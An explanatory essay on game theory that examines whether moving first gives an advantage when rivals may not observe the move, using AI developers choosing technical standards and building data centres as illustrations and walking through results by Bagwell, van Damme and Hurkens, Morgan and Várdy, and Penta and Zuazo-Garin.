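# First-mover advantage in AI races when rivals may not see each other's moves

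## Moving first and being seen to move first

In game theory, a first-mover advantage is the gain a player makes by committing to an action before a rival chooses, so that the rival has to adapt. The player who moves first in time is the leader and the other is the follower. The textbook case, which goes back to the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg in 1934, has two firms each decide how much to produce. The leader commits to a large output. If the follower did the same, the price would fall too far, so it produces less than it otherwise would. The leader earns more than if both firms had chosen at once, and the follower earns less.

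An AI company that commits early to a huge data centre, or a government that commits early to a national AI programme, may hope that its rivals will give way. But developers and states keep much of their work secret, and on the standard account a rival cannot adapt to a commitment it has not seen. Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2022), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, proved that in some games, doubt about whether the follower saw the move is enough to give the leader its advantage, even if that doubt arises only many levels up in the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Their theorem is not about AI, so each application to an AI race needs its own argument.

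The phrase "first-mover advantage" covers both moving earlier and having the rival see the move. The economist Kyle Bagwell set out to separate the two in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995). He pointed out that models of commitment assume both that somebody moves first and that the next player observes the move perfectly. The story of the two firms needs both assumptions. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) likewise says that the leader's classic advantage depends on the second firm perfectly observing the first firm's output.

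The leader's commitment must also be absolute, with no way of backtracking, according to *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017). This requirement is easy to overlook because the textbook story takes it for granted. If the leader could quietly revise its output later, the follower would be seeing only a plan and would have little reason to cut production.

### One game, seen and unseen

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, have each designed a technical standard for how AI agents from different companies exchange requests. Each must now build its products around one of the two standards. The agents can work together only if both developers pick the same standard, and each developer would prefer that the shared standard be its own. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

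| | B adopts standard A | B adopts standard B |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts standard A** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts standard B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Game theorists call this kind of game a Battle of the Sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go.

Suppose A moves first, irreversibly, and B sees the move. We can solve the game by working backward from B's choice. If A has adopted standard A, B gets 2 by matching it and 0 by refusing, so B matches. If A has adopted standard B, B matches that too and gets 4. A can anticipate both responses, so it knows it will get 4 from standard A and 2 from standard B. It therefore adopts standard A, and B follows.

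A leader's *Stackelberg action* is the action it would choose if it were certain that the follower would see it. For A, this is standard A. The *Stackelberg outcome* is that action paired with the follower's best reply, which here puts both developers on standard A. If B were the leader, its Stackelberg action would be standard B and the payoffs would be swapped. Going first is worth 2 points to either developer.

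Suppose A still commits in March and B in June, but in June B doesn't know what A chose. Game theorists treat this as a *static game*, one in which neither player sees the other's action before choosing, and the three months between the choices make no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that when a model has players choose "simultaneously", the assumption is about what they know and believe about each other's choices, not about when they choose.

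The outcome of the static game is much less clear. The usual tool is the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of actions in which each is a best reply to the other. Both developers using standard A is an equilibrium, because either would fall to 0 by switching alone. The same is true of standard B. In a third equilibrium, each developer chooses at random, picking its own favourite two times out of three. Hammond (2007), in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance*, computes these probabilities for the same game with every payoff halved, which doesn't change them. With the payoffs in the table, each developer then expects 4/3, less than the 2 it would get if both used its rival's standard, and they end up with incompatible products five times out of nine. The definition of equilibrium does not favour A for having moved in March.

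Even equilibrium may assume too much, because it requires each side to be right about what the other will do, and two rivals who choose once, in secret, have no obvious way of making sure that they are. A weaker approach is to consider only what each player could sensibly do. An action is *rationalisable* if it survives the repeated removal of actions that are never a best reply to any belief still allowed. For example, A might also have the option of staying out of the market for a sure payoff of 1. Whatever A believes about B, one of the two standards gives A an expected payoff of at least 4/3, so staying out is never a best reply and is removed. If B takes A to be rational, it then has no reason to prepare for A staying out, so any action of B's that made sense only as a reply to that is removed too. The process continues until no more actions can be removed.

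In the two-standards game as it stands, no action can be eliminated. A can justify choosing standard A if it expects B to give way, and standard B if it expects B to stand firm. B can reason in the same way. Every action is therefore rationalisable, and all four cells of the table are possible, including the two in which both developers get nothing because each wrongly predicted the other's choice.

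### The Kreps hypothesis

On the standard account, A's head start is worth 2 points if B sees the move and has no particular value if B does not. Hammond traces the reasoning for the second case to John von Neumann, who argued in 1928 that a game that unfolds over time can be replaced, without loss, by a table in which each player picks a complete plan without knowing anyone else's. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025) say more simply in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* that B's decision cannot depend on an action B does not observe, so people should behave exactly as they would if they chose at the same moment.

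People sometimes seem to treat moving first as an advantage even when nobody can see the move. In 1990 the economist David Kreps described playing a Battle of the Sexes with students at Stanford, in a passage quoted at length in the working-paper version of *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge* (Penta and Zuazo-Garin, 2021). He wrote that over 70 percent of the time, players seemed to understand that whoever "moves" first gets his or her preferred equilibrium, although the order of moves is not supposed to matter. He added that formal theory "has said little or nothing about where these expectations come from". The idea that timing alone favours the earlier mover, with nothing observed, is now called the Kreps hypothesis. Kreps called his evidence casual, and it should carry little weight on its own. Later laboratory work found timing effects in some games and none in others.

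Hammond tried to explain the pattern without giving up on rational players. He supposes that A could send B a message after making its choice and before B makes its own. Sending the message would not itself affect payoffs or bind either developer. A would say that it had adopted standard A and that B had better do the same, and B would have good reason to listen. Because both developers can predict this message, they can act as though A had sent it.

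However, B can ignore whatever A says. Hammond proves that allowing this kind of talk does not by itself rule out any of the equilibria, and he reaches a single outcome only by adding a condition on which suggestions count as credible. The condition may seem natural, but much of the leader's advantage comes from it, and a developer that stood to lose 2 points by acting on what A says might well want a better argument for it.

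### What could count as a first move in an AI race

Game theorists take the leader's action as given. In an AI race, someone has to judge what counts as that action, and the candidates differ considerably in how firmly they commit the leader and how easily a rival could detect them.

A data-centre commitment is the closest thing to Stackelberg's large output. Once a company has bought the land, signed for the electricity and paid for the chips, much of the money is sunk, whatever it decides later. It could still lease the capacity to somebody else, so it is committed to having computing power but only loosely to any particular use of it. The commitment is also hard to hide, because buildings of that size need permits and grid connections and show up in satellite images. Rivals still cannot tell from the images what the owner plans to run inside.

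The start of a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model, is much easier to conceal. Outsiders may hear of it only when the model comes out, and the developer may have used the model internally for some time before that. But starting a run is a rather weak commitment, at least in the early days, because the developer can stop at any time. It would lose the computing time already used but keep the chips, the staff and the data.

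When a developer publicly announces that it will stop training models above some size, rivals may not be able to tell whether it has actually stopped. From the outside, a cluster of chips that has stopped training may look much like one that is still training. A halt is also easy to reverse unless the developer gives something up along with it, for instance by selling the chips or letting an outside inspector decide when work may resume.

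The most important case here is an action that is both hard to reverse and hard to see, and none of these three is a clear example. Decisions deeper inside the company may be better examples. A developer might commit most of next year's computing capacity to one line of research under contracts that are expensive to break. In the two-standards game, it might build standard A into hardware that a factory has already begun to produce. A rival could learn of such a decision late, or never.

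Irreversibility also affects which side counts as the leader. Penta and Zuazo-Garin note that a situation where only one side's action might be observed can arise without an agreed order of moves, if both sides accept that only one of them cannot take its action back. A company that has spent money on construction and cannot recover it might count as the leader against a rival that can still change its mind, regardless of which made its plans first.

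### What each side believes about the other

In the static game, B does not see A's choice. The analysis so far has also implicitly assumed that A knows this, that B knows that A knows, and so on. Penta and Zuazo-Garin argue that real firms are seldom in that position. A firm may worry that its decision will leak. Even if it doesn't, it may think that its competitor worries about leaks, or that the competitor thinks the firm does.

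A *belief hierarchy* is a complete list of such beliefs for one player. A's hierarchy starts with the probability A assigns to B seeing its choice. The next entries are what A believes about B's beliefs on this question, then what A believes B believes about A's beliefs, and so on without end. B has a hierarchy too. By June, B knows whether it saw A's choice, but it can still be unsure whether A expected in March that B would see it.

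There is *common belief* that the move is hidden if everyone believes (with probability 1) that it is hidden, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. This condition is demanding, because two developers could agree that B saw nothing, be certain that they agree, and be certain of that in turn, through ten rounds, and still lack common belief because of some doubt at the eleventh. Doubt that enters at a later step, without changing a player's own opinion about whether the move is hidden, is called *higher-order doubt*. It is hard to imagine how anyone outside the two companies could measure it, or how the companies themselves could be sure it was absent.

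The textbook answers cover only the extremes. If both developers take it for granted that B will see the move, A gets its standard and 4 points. If there is common belief that B will not see it, theory does not rule out any cell of the table. Two real developers would probably be somewhere between these extremes, where the textbook answers do not establish who gains. In that case, A has irreversibly committed to its own standard. B probably did not see this, and A probably realises that, but neither is quite sure what the other believes about whether the move was visible. Asking would not resolve the uncertainty, because neither has much reason to trust a rival's answer.

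## What happens when the first move is seen imperfectly

Suppose B gets a report of A's move, and the report is occasionally wrong. Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* that even a report that is right 99 times in 100 can be worth nothing to the leader.

His example limits each of the two firms to two actions, S and C. S stands for Stackelberg and C for Cournot, the French economist whose model has firms choose their output at the same time. C is a moderate output for both firms. S is a large output for the leader, A, and a reduced output for the follower, B, which cuts back to make room. The outputs could also represent two developers' data-centre capacity.

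| | B plays S | B plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **A plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

B's best reply is always to play the same letter as A. If B sees A's move perfectly, A gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so A plays S and B cuts back by playing S too. If B sees nothing, A does better with C whether B plays S (6 rather than 5) or C (4 rather than 3). B can work this out and also plays C, so each gets 4. A therefore gains 1 point from being seen, and B loses 2. Penta and Zuazo-Garin's theorem also doesn't cover this game, because A always prefers C when its move is unseen.

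### Why a confident follower ignores the signal

B now receives a signal, "s" or "c", that matches A's action 99 percent of the time. The first question is whether A could play S in a *pure* equilibrium, one in which nobody chooses at random.

There is no equilibrium in which A plays S for certain. B would correctly expect S and treat a "c" signal as an error, so it would cut back by playing S after either signal. A could then switch to C without any reaction from B and get 6. It is an equilibrium for A to play C for certain, because B then dismisses an "s" signal as an error and plays C regardless. A gets 4 and would get only 3 by switching to S.

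The argument holds equally well at 99.9999 percent accuracy. At exactly 100 percent, though, B can't see a "c" if A has played S, so B can no longer dismiss a "c" as an error and has to respond to it.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give the general result that the pure equilibria of the noisy game are the same as those of the static game, as long as the follower has a single best reply to each of the leader's actions. This is less damaging to A in the two-standards game, where the static equilibria on standard A and on standard B both remain equilibria under noise. A can still get the outcome it prefers, though a nearly perfect signal no longer guarantees it.

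It is strange that B's confidence about A's plan outweighs any evidence about what A did. Kim's *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals* loosens this rule by letting B give up its assumption about A when the signal would be very unlikely if the assumption were true. B can then answer "c" with C, so A has a reason to play S. With Bagwell's payoffs, this works if the error rate is below one in four. But both playing C is still an equilibrium under Kim's rule, so the leader's advantage is possible but not guaranteed.

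### Letting the leader randomise

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out *mixed* equilibria, in which players choose at random with particular odds. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

To find it when the signal is 99 percent accurate, suppose A plays S with probability 0.99 and C with probability 0.01. B can get a "c" because A played S and the signal was wrong, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01, or because A played C and the signal was right, which has probability 0.01 × 0.99. These probabilities are equal, so after a "c" B thinks A is equally likely to have played S or C and is indifferent between its own two moves. After an "s", B is almost sure that A played S, so it cuts back.

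After a "c", B must cut back with a probability *r* that leaves A willing to randomise. If A plays S, B cuts back with probability 0.99 + 0.01*r*, and A's expected payoff is 3 + 2(0.99 + 0.01*r*). If A plays C, B cuts back with probability 0.01 + 0.99*r*, and A's expected payoff is 4 + 2(0.01 + 0.99*r*). The two payoffs are equal when *r* is about 0.49. A then regains nearly all of the first-mover advantage, earning about 4.99 compared with 4 in the pure equilibrium, while B earns about 2.01 instead of 4.

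In a third equilibrium, A plays S only 1 percent of the time and earns about 4.01. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, used a computer to confirm that there are no others at 99 percent accuracy. He also found that the equilibrium with a high chance of S exists as long as the signal is right at least three times in four. At 90 percent accuracy, by the same calculation as above, A still earns 4.875. The result extends at least in part to games with more than two players. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that, except for special coincidences of payoffs, at least one outcome of the perfectly observed game can be approximated when the noise is small.

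The noisy game has one equilibrium where moving first is worth almost a full point and another where it is worth nothing. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how to choose between equilibria selects the one that favours the leader. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, were less sure. They modelled populations of players who gradually move towards actions that have earned higher payoffs, and most of their learning processes allowed the players to settle on C or made that the only long-run outcome. One reason is that the pure equilibrium is *strict*, meaning that a player who departs from it alone does worse. In the mixed equilibrium, A is indifferent between S and C, so its own payoffs give it no reason to keep mixing them at exactly 99 to 1. Huck and Müller's laboratory subjects nonetheless ended up closer to the leader's preferred outcome.

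The randomising need not be deliberate. Oechssler and Schlag mention a 1996 result by Adolph that commitment regains its value if players also make mistakes in carrying out their own choices. Suppose A intends S but, because of internal mistakes, does C 2 percent of the time. The signal is still wrong 1 percent of the time. When B gets a "c", a mistake by A is now about twice as likely as a false report, so B believes the signal and plays C. A would then do worse by choosing C on purpose, because B would probably find out and respond. If B expects A to intend C instead, an "s" becomes believable for the same reason, and A does better by switching to S, so the equilibrium that was bad for the leader disappears.

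This seems a better answer to Bagwell than finely balanced odds. Large organisations sometimes fail to carry out their plans, and a rival that knows this has a reason to pay attention to what it sees. But the answer requires B's information to be more reliable than A's execution, which may be unlikely when A is trying to keep the project secret.

### When the follower must pay to look

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy 2004) studies a follower who can learn exactly what the leader did, but only by paying a fee. The results match those for noise, according to the summary in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy 2005). In pure equilibria, any fee, however small, destroys the leader's advantage, because B is already certain of A's move and won't pay to confirm it. If A knows that B won't look,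 A plays C.

A mixed equilibrium again preserves the leader's advantage if the fee for looking is low. With Bagwell's payoffs and a fee of 0.01, A plays C 1 percent of the time. B gains 1 point by looking when A has played C, so looking is worth 0.01 on average, which equals the fee. B looks half the time and otherwise cuts back without looking. S always gives A 5, and C gives it 4 when B looks and 6 when B doesn't, which also averages 5. A therefore keeps the full value of its first move. B gets 2.01, less than the 4 it would get in the pure equilibrium, where it never looks.

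Morgan and Várdy found that randomising does not help the leader in a *contest*, where rivals spend money or effort to win a prize and can choose any amount. In an illustrative example that fits their model, the prize is worth 300 to A and 200 to B, and each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If both choose at once, A spends 72 and B spends 48, and their expected profits are 108 and 32. If A goes first and B sees its spending for free, A spends 112.5, which discourages B, and B spends 37.5. A's expected profit rises to 112.5 and B's falls to 12.5.

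Suppose B must pay a small fee to see how much A spends. If B expects A to spend 112.5, it has no reason to pay the fee and can just spend 37.5. But if B isn't looking, A would rather spend about 69 against that 37.5 and save the difference. B can foresee this, so it won't expect A to spend 112.5. A and B end up back at spending 72 and 48 respectively, as if A had never moved first.

A can't regain the first-mover advantage by randomising, because whatever chance it assigns to B looking, one level of spending is better than all the others. In Bagwell's game, by contrast, A had only two actions and could be indifferent between them. Morgan and Várdy also let each player choose when to move. The second player knew for free that its rival had acted, but had to pay to learn how much the rival had spent. The leader still gained nothing. In this model, if a rival knew that an AI developer had started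 a large project but had to pay to learn the project's size, the developer would get no strategic benefit from the rival's knowledge.

The conclusion reverses in what they call a *tournament*, where B, the second player, can pay to see A's result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Their example is a long jumper who sees how far a rival has jumped but not how hard the rival tried. Even if B knows A's exact effort, it can't know the result without looking. B therefore looks if the fee is small enough, and A keeps its whole advantage. B might prefer to be known for never looking, but it can't make others believe that.

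An AI race could resemble either case. A developer's spending on training is like effort, while the finished model's abilities depend partly on luck. If rivals react mainly to what a model can do, the tournament may be the better comparison. But they would see those abilities long after the spending decision, when their own plans may be hard to change.

Morgan and Vardy (2013) extended the negative result to several standard models, including the one in which two firms choose output. They also found that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational. This fits the example of A's blunders, because B has a reason to look once it can't predict A perfectly.

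### Spying with adjustable accuracy

Real intelligence work usually gives a partial view of a rival's move. In Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, the follower chooses how accurate its information will be. Greater accuracy costs more, and perfect accuracy is prohibitively expensive. Pelosse compares this to a firm investing in an intelligence service.

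If the leader is the favourite to win, Pelosse finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. The leader earns even more than it would if the follower saw everything for free. As in the earlier models, the leader's unpredictability makes information worth buying, and once the follower buys it, the leader's effort can influence the follower. When the leader doesn't randomise, the follower has nothing to learn and the outcomes are the same as in the static game.

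This appears to contradict Morgan and Várdy, and Pelosse attributes the difference to the all-or-nothing choice between seeing and not seeing in their model. Pelosse's result also depends on other assumptions. The leader can be thought of as letting a trusted party draw its action with agreed odds, which would remove the temptation to pick its favourite action instead. When the follower's source gives a worthless report, the model draws that report with the same odds as the leader's real action. It is hard to think of an actual intelligence service whose errors would follow the rival's plans so closely, so the result is perhaps best taken as showing that spying can help its target.

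### Leaks with known odds

A leak differs from a noisy signal in that B knows whether a leak has occurred. *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) analyses a game where B sees A's action with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing. A knows *p* but must choose without knowing whether B will see the action.

In their example, two firms, A and B, get 6 each if both choose moderate outputs. If A chooses a large output, A gets 7 and B gets 2 when B gives way, and A gets 4 and B gets 1 when it doesn't. If A chooses a moderate output and B still gives way, A gets 10 and B gets 4.

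Suppose everyone expects A to choose the large output, so B gives way even when it doesn't see A's move. If A chose the moderate output instead, it would earn 6 if B sees the move and 10 if B doesn't, for an average of 10 − 4*p*. This is no better than the 7 it gets from the large output when *p* is at least 3/4, so A can then sustain the large output and its first-mover advantage. Now suppose everyone expects the moderate output, which gives A 6. Switching to the large output would earn A 7 if B sees the move and 4 if B doesn't, for an average of 4 + 3*p*. This is better than 6 only if *p* exceeds 2/3, so A gains nothing from going first when *p* is below 2/3. When *p* is between 2/3 and 3/4, A has to randomise, and its expected payoff rises from 6 to 7 as *p* increases.

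With Bagwell's payoffs, both cut-offs are 1/2, so a 60 percent chance of a leak would give A its full 5 points without any randomising. In the pure equilibrium, a signal that is 99 percent accurate gives A only 4, because B can dismiss the signal as a mistake, which it can't do with a leak.

When *p* is above 3/4 in Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, B gets 2 whether or not it sees the move, so seeing does B no harm in itself. B is worse off because A knows that B will probably see the move and has chosen its action accordingly. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer use this distinction between what B knows and what A thinks B knows to question the results that began with Bagwell. Those results need a follower who is completely certain of the leader's behaviour, and they think such a follower rarely exists outside a model. Their point is persuasive, but a follower's wish to look makes a leader's advantage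 possible without guaranteeing it. In their own example, A gains nothing from a leak with a probability of one half.

A small chance of a leak also leaves both standards possible in the two-standards game. Suppose A and B agree that the chance is 1 percent, and both expect standard B. If A chooses standard B, it gets 2. If it commits to standard A instead, it gets 4 if B sees the move and 0 otherwise, or 0.04 on average. A therefore chooses standard B, even though it moves first. Standard A becomes the only equilibrium when the chance of a leak exceeds one half.

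The calculation assumes that the 1 percent is a *common prior*, a probability that both sides start from and that each knows the other starts from. The models of noise, fees and spying also assume that the players agree on how observation works. In all of them, B can be unsure what A did, and A can be unsure whether B saw it, but each knows the odds the other is using.

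## How doubt about being seen favours the earlier mover

If A and B agree that there is a 1 percent chance of a leak, the two-standards game can still end on either standard, so moving first in secret does not guarantee A an advantage. Penta and Zuazo-Garin drop the assumption that the two sides agree on the odds. In their model, A can be certain that B saw nothing while B thinks A expects B to have seen everything. The two sides can also be right about each other's opinions but misunderstand each other a few levels further up, in their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

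Their leading example keeps the payoffs of the two-standards game and adds a third option. To continue the AI standards illustration, which is not theirs, suppose an industry body has published a third standard, C. Neither developer likes C much, but their agents could work together if both adopted it.

| | B adopts standard A | B adopts standard B | B adopts standard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A adopts standard A** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
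| **A adopts standard B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts standard C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If there is common belief that B sees nothing, all nine cells remain possible, for the same reason that all four did in the smaller game. Even standard C remains possible, although both developers would do better on either of the other two standards.

### Who knows what

Both developers know that A moves first. The model has two possible *states of the world*. In state ω0, B chooses without seeing A's action, and in state ω1, B sees A's action exactly before choosing. A never sees B's action, because A has already committed by the time B chooses, so the doubt is one-sided. The general model also allows two-sided doubt, where either side's action might leak and neither side is sure to get the advantage.

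B always knows which state it is in, because it either has the information or lacks it. A doesn't learn the state before it chooses. A can give ω0 a probability of 1, but it has no evidence that rules out ω1. The two sides can therefore have common belief that the move is hidden, but never common knowledge of it.

Both developers know the payoffs, know that they both know them, and so on. Penta and Zuazo-Garin also rule out ties by requiring that each player have exactly one best reply to each of its rival's actions, and that no two actions give a leader the same payoff when its rival makes its best reply. The table meets both conditions, since the best reply is always to match, and matching gives A 4, 2 or 1, depending on the action.

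A player's *type* consists of its whole belief hierarchy and whether it has seen its rival's action. A has only one type, but B doesn't know which, so B has to consider what each possible type of A would do.

Penta and Zuazo-Garin then ask what each type could do under *rationality and common belief in rationality*. Each developer chooses a best reply to something it could believe, each believes that the other does so, each believes that the other believes this, and so on. If B has seen A's action, it gives its best reply, which here means matching A's standard. For every other type, they repeatedly remove actions as in the definition of rationalisable actions, but also require the belief that justifies an action to fit the type's own hierarchy. For example, if A is certain of ω0, it can't justify an action by supposing that B will see that action. The actions that survive for a type *t*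 make up the set R(*t*).

According to Penta and Zuazo-Garin, this procedure assumes less than virtually any standard solution concept for games that unfold over time. This makes their result stronger, because if the procedure leaves a type with only one action, the other actions are also ruled out under more demanding concepts.

### The infection argument

The proof starts with a type of A that has only one sensible action, then works out the best replies of other types one at a time. In the table below, the letter in each type's name identifies the developer.

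| Type | Does it think B saw A's move? | Which rival does it expect to face? | What it adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Yes, and takes this to be common belief | A B that saw the move | Standard A |
| B1 | No | A0 | Standard A |
| A2 | No | B1 | Standard A |
| B3 | No | A2 | Standard A |

A0 expects B to match whatever it does, so it compares payoffs of 4, 2 and 1 and adopts standard A. B1 has seen nothing, but it thinks it is facing A0 and so expects standard A. It gets 2 by matching and 0 otherwise.

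A2 is certain that B saw nothing, so it believes its move can't influence B. But it also thinks it is facing B1, which will adopt standard A anyway. A2 therefore expects a payoff of 4 from standard A and nothing from the other two standards. B3 expects to face A2 and reasons as B1 did. The chain continues this way without end, and every type in it has only one rationalisable action.

The number in a type's name is the number of levels at which its beliefs match common belief that the move is hidden. A2 believes that B saw nothing, and that B believes this too. Its beliefs first differ at the third level, where A2 thinks that B thinks that A expects B to see the move. A10's beliefs first differ at the eleventh level. Although the beliefs of A10 and B11 match common belief at many levels, both types still have to adopt standard A.

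A similar chain can't lead to standard B. It would have to start with a developer that would adopt standard B whatever it expected its rival to do. A adopts standard A if B can see its move, and A can never see B's choice, so neither developer is in that position. B can still hope that A will choose standard B, but only by supposing that A expects B to choose it, that A thinks B expects A to choose it, and so on in a circle. Because the order of moves determines whose preferred standard can start a chain, Penta and Zuazo-Garin conclude that timing, together with irreversible choices, may determine who gets the advantage even if nobody sees any moves.

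Each type in this chain is certain which type it faces, and at least one of the two real developers must be mistaken about the other. But the argument doesn't need so much certainty. Suppose B gives a probability *q* to facing a type that will adopt standard A and has no idea what A will do otherwise. Standard A then gives B at least 2*q*, and standard B gives it at most 4(1 − *q*), so B must adopt standard A if *q* is above 2/3. A compares 4*q* with 2(1 − *q*), so it only needs a probability above 1/3. The argument therefore still works with a fair amount of uncertainty at every step. But if B gave only a 10 percent probability at some step to facing the previous type, this argument would stop there.

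The early steps are also much easier to imagine than the later ones. B1 could be a developer that knows nothing about its rival's plans but thinks the rival overestimates how much it knows. A company that has suffered leaks might well assume that its competitors know what it is doing, and a competitor might know that it assumes this. It is hard to say what holding an opinion at the eleventh level would mean for a company. Penta and Zuazo-Garin suggest only that players may behave *as if* they reasoned this way, not that they actually do.

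### How strongly the leader must expect to be seen

The chain started with an A that took B's seeing the move for granted, but an A that merely thinks it likely will do. Suppose A gives a probability *p* to B *not* seeing its action. Write u(*a*, *b*) for A's payoff when A adopts *a* and B adopts *b*, and b\*(*a*) for B's best reply to *a*. If B hasn't seen the move, A has to guess what it will do, so let η(*b*) be the probability A then gives to B adopting *b*. A's expected payoff from *a* is

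EU(*a*) = *p* · Σ η(*b*) · u(*a*, *b*) + (1 − *p*) · u(*a*, b\*(*a*)),

where the sum is over all of B's actions. The part multiplied by *p* is the payoff in the static game, where A's choice has no effect on B. The part multiplied by 1 − *p* is the payoff of a leader that B can see. A has to choose one action that does well in this mixture of the two games.

With the payoffs above, B always matches A's move if it sees it. A does best if B also matches when it doesn't see the move, and worst if B never matches in that case.

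| A adopts | Highest expected payoff | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Standard A | 4 | 4(1 − *p*) |
| Standard B | 2 | 2(1 − *p*) |
| Standard C | 1 | 1 − *p* |

Standard A is certain to be the best choice as long as its lowest payoff is above the highest payoff from the alternatives. It beats standard B if 4(1 − *p*) > 2, which means that *p* is below 1/2. It beats standard C if 4(1 − *p*) > 1, which means that *p* is below 3/4. This gives three ranges:

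- If *p* is below 1/2, only standard A survives. At *p* = 0.4, it gives A at least 2.4, and nothing else can give more than 2.
- From 1/2 up to but not including 3/4, standards A and B survive. At *p* = 0.6, standard A might give only 1.6, so an A that expects an unsighted B to choose standard B does better by choosing it too. Standard C can never give more than 1.
- From 3/4 upwards, all three survive. At *p* = 0.8, standard A might give only 0.8, so even standard C is a best reply for an A that expects an unsighted B to choose it.

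Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2018) work through these payoffs line by line in *Rationalizability and Observability*, an early version of the paper. In their example, either player might be the one whose action leaks, but A's cut-offs are the same when only A's action might leak.

The lowest cut-off makes the infection argument less demanding. If A thinks B is more likely than not to see its move, A adopts standard A whatever it expects B to do without seeing the move. A needs to believe only that B would respond rationally to what it saw. B1, the second type in the chain, therefore needs to think only that A puts the chance of a leak above one half, not that A is certain of one.

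Doubt by itself isn't enough, as the highest cut-off shows. Suppose both developers agree that there is a 10 percent chance of a leak, each knows that the other agrees, and so on. Then *p* is 0.9 and all three standards survive, even though nobody at any level has ruled out that B will see the move. In the early version of their paper, Penta and Zuazo-Garin wrote that the advantage arises whenever higher-order beliefs don't rule it out. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the formal result makes an exception for special belief hierarchies, such as an agreed 10 percent chance. For A to have the advantage, someone at some level must think that somebody thinks a leak is likely, and the beliefs in between must be firm enough to pass this on.

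### Which actions a chain can reach

For games in general, Penta and Zuazo-Garin collect all the actions that can be the *only* rationalisable choice for some type. They call the leader's set 𝓑₁ and the follower's set 𝓑₂ (the script letter has nothing to do with developer B). Under one-sided doubt, the sets can be built up as follows:

1. Put the leader's Stackelberg action in 𝓑₁ and leave 𝓑₂ empty.
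2. Add to 𝓑₂ every action that is the follower's single best reply to some belief that gives positive probability only to actions in 𝓑₁.
3. Add to 𝓑₁ every action that alone maximises EU(*a*) for some *p* between 0 and 1 and some η that gives positive probability only to actions in 𝓑₂.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until they add nothing new.

The procedure starts from the Stackelberg action, and every later step follows from it. It must stop because each player has a finite number of actions. Penta and Zuazo-Garin's method extends earlier work on doubt about payoffs. In the best-known version of that work, by Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), any action can be a starting point.

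In the game with three standards, standard A goes into 𝓑₁ first. B's only best reply to it is standard A, which goes into 𝓑₂. If an unsighted B adopts standard A, then A gets 4 from adopting it too, whatever the value of *p*, and less from anything else. This adds nothing new, so each set contains only standard A. Standards B and C are in neither set because no type is ever forced to choose them.

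The *robust predictions* for a type *t*, written RP(*t*), come from repeating the earlier removal procedure, but starting from 𝓑₁ and 𝓑₂ instead of all actions. RP(*t*) is therefore never larger than R(*t*). In this example, if there is common belief that the move is hidden, R(*t*) contains all three standards, while RP(*t*) contains only standard A.

### Nearly every hierarchy gives the same answer

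To say what is robust, Penta and Zuazo-Garin need a measure of how close two types are. Two types are close if their beliefs nearly agree over the first several levels, and closer if they nearly agree over more levels, even if their beliefs at all higher levels differ completely. By this measure, A10 is close to an A that has common belief that its move is hidden, and A100 is closer.

Theorem 2 covers one-sided doubt. Its first part is that RP(*t*) always contains at least one action, and that if RP rules out an action for a type *t*, it also rules it out for all types close enough to *t*. Small errors in describing the players' beliefs therefore can't bring back an action that RP has excluded.

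The second part concerns *finite* types, which are those that can be described with a finite list of types for both players. For any finite type *t* and any action *s* in RP(*t*), there is a sequence of types *t*¹, *t*², *t*³ and so on that approaches *t*, with

R(*tⁿ*) = RP(*tⁿ*) = {*s*} for every *n*.

Some types arbitrarily close to *t* have *s* as their only rationalisable action. No prediction sharper than RP(*t*) is safe, because one that left out *s* would be wrong for those types. The same result holds for two-sided doubt (Theorem 1), where both players' Stackelberg actions are seeds and the sets can be larger.

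The theorems imply that, on an *open and dense* set of types, R(*t*) contains exactly one strategy, the same one as RP(*t*). "Open" means that if a type belongs to the set, so does every type close enough to it. "Dense" means that there are members of the set arbitrarily close to any type. For example, the set of nonzero numbers is open because a small enough step from any of them won't reach zero, and dense because any step from zero, however small, lands on one of them.

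Proposition 3 applies this to the first-mover advantage. Let (*a*₁, *a*₂) be the Stackelberg outcome, with the leader's action first. If (*a*₁, *a*₂) is also a Nash equilibrium of the static game, then there is an open and dense set of types for which

- R(*t*) = {*a*₁} if *t* is a type of the leader;
- R(*t*) = {*a*₂} if *t* is a type of the follower that has seen nothing.

A follower that has seen the leader's move plays its best reply. In the game with three standards, the Stackelberg outcome is for both developers to adopt standard A, which is also an equilibrium of the static game. So outside the exceptional cases, developer A gets 4 and developer B gets 2, as they would if B were certain to see A's move.

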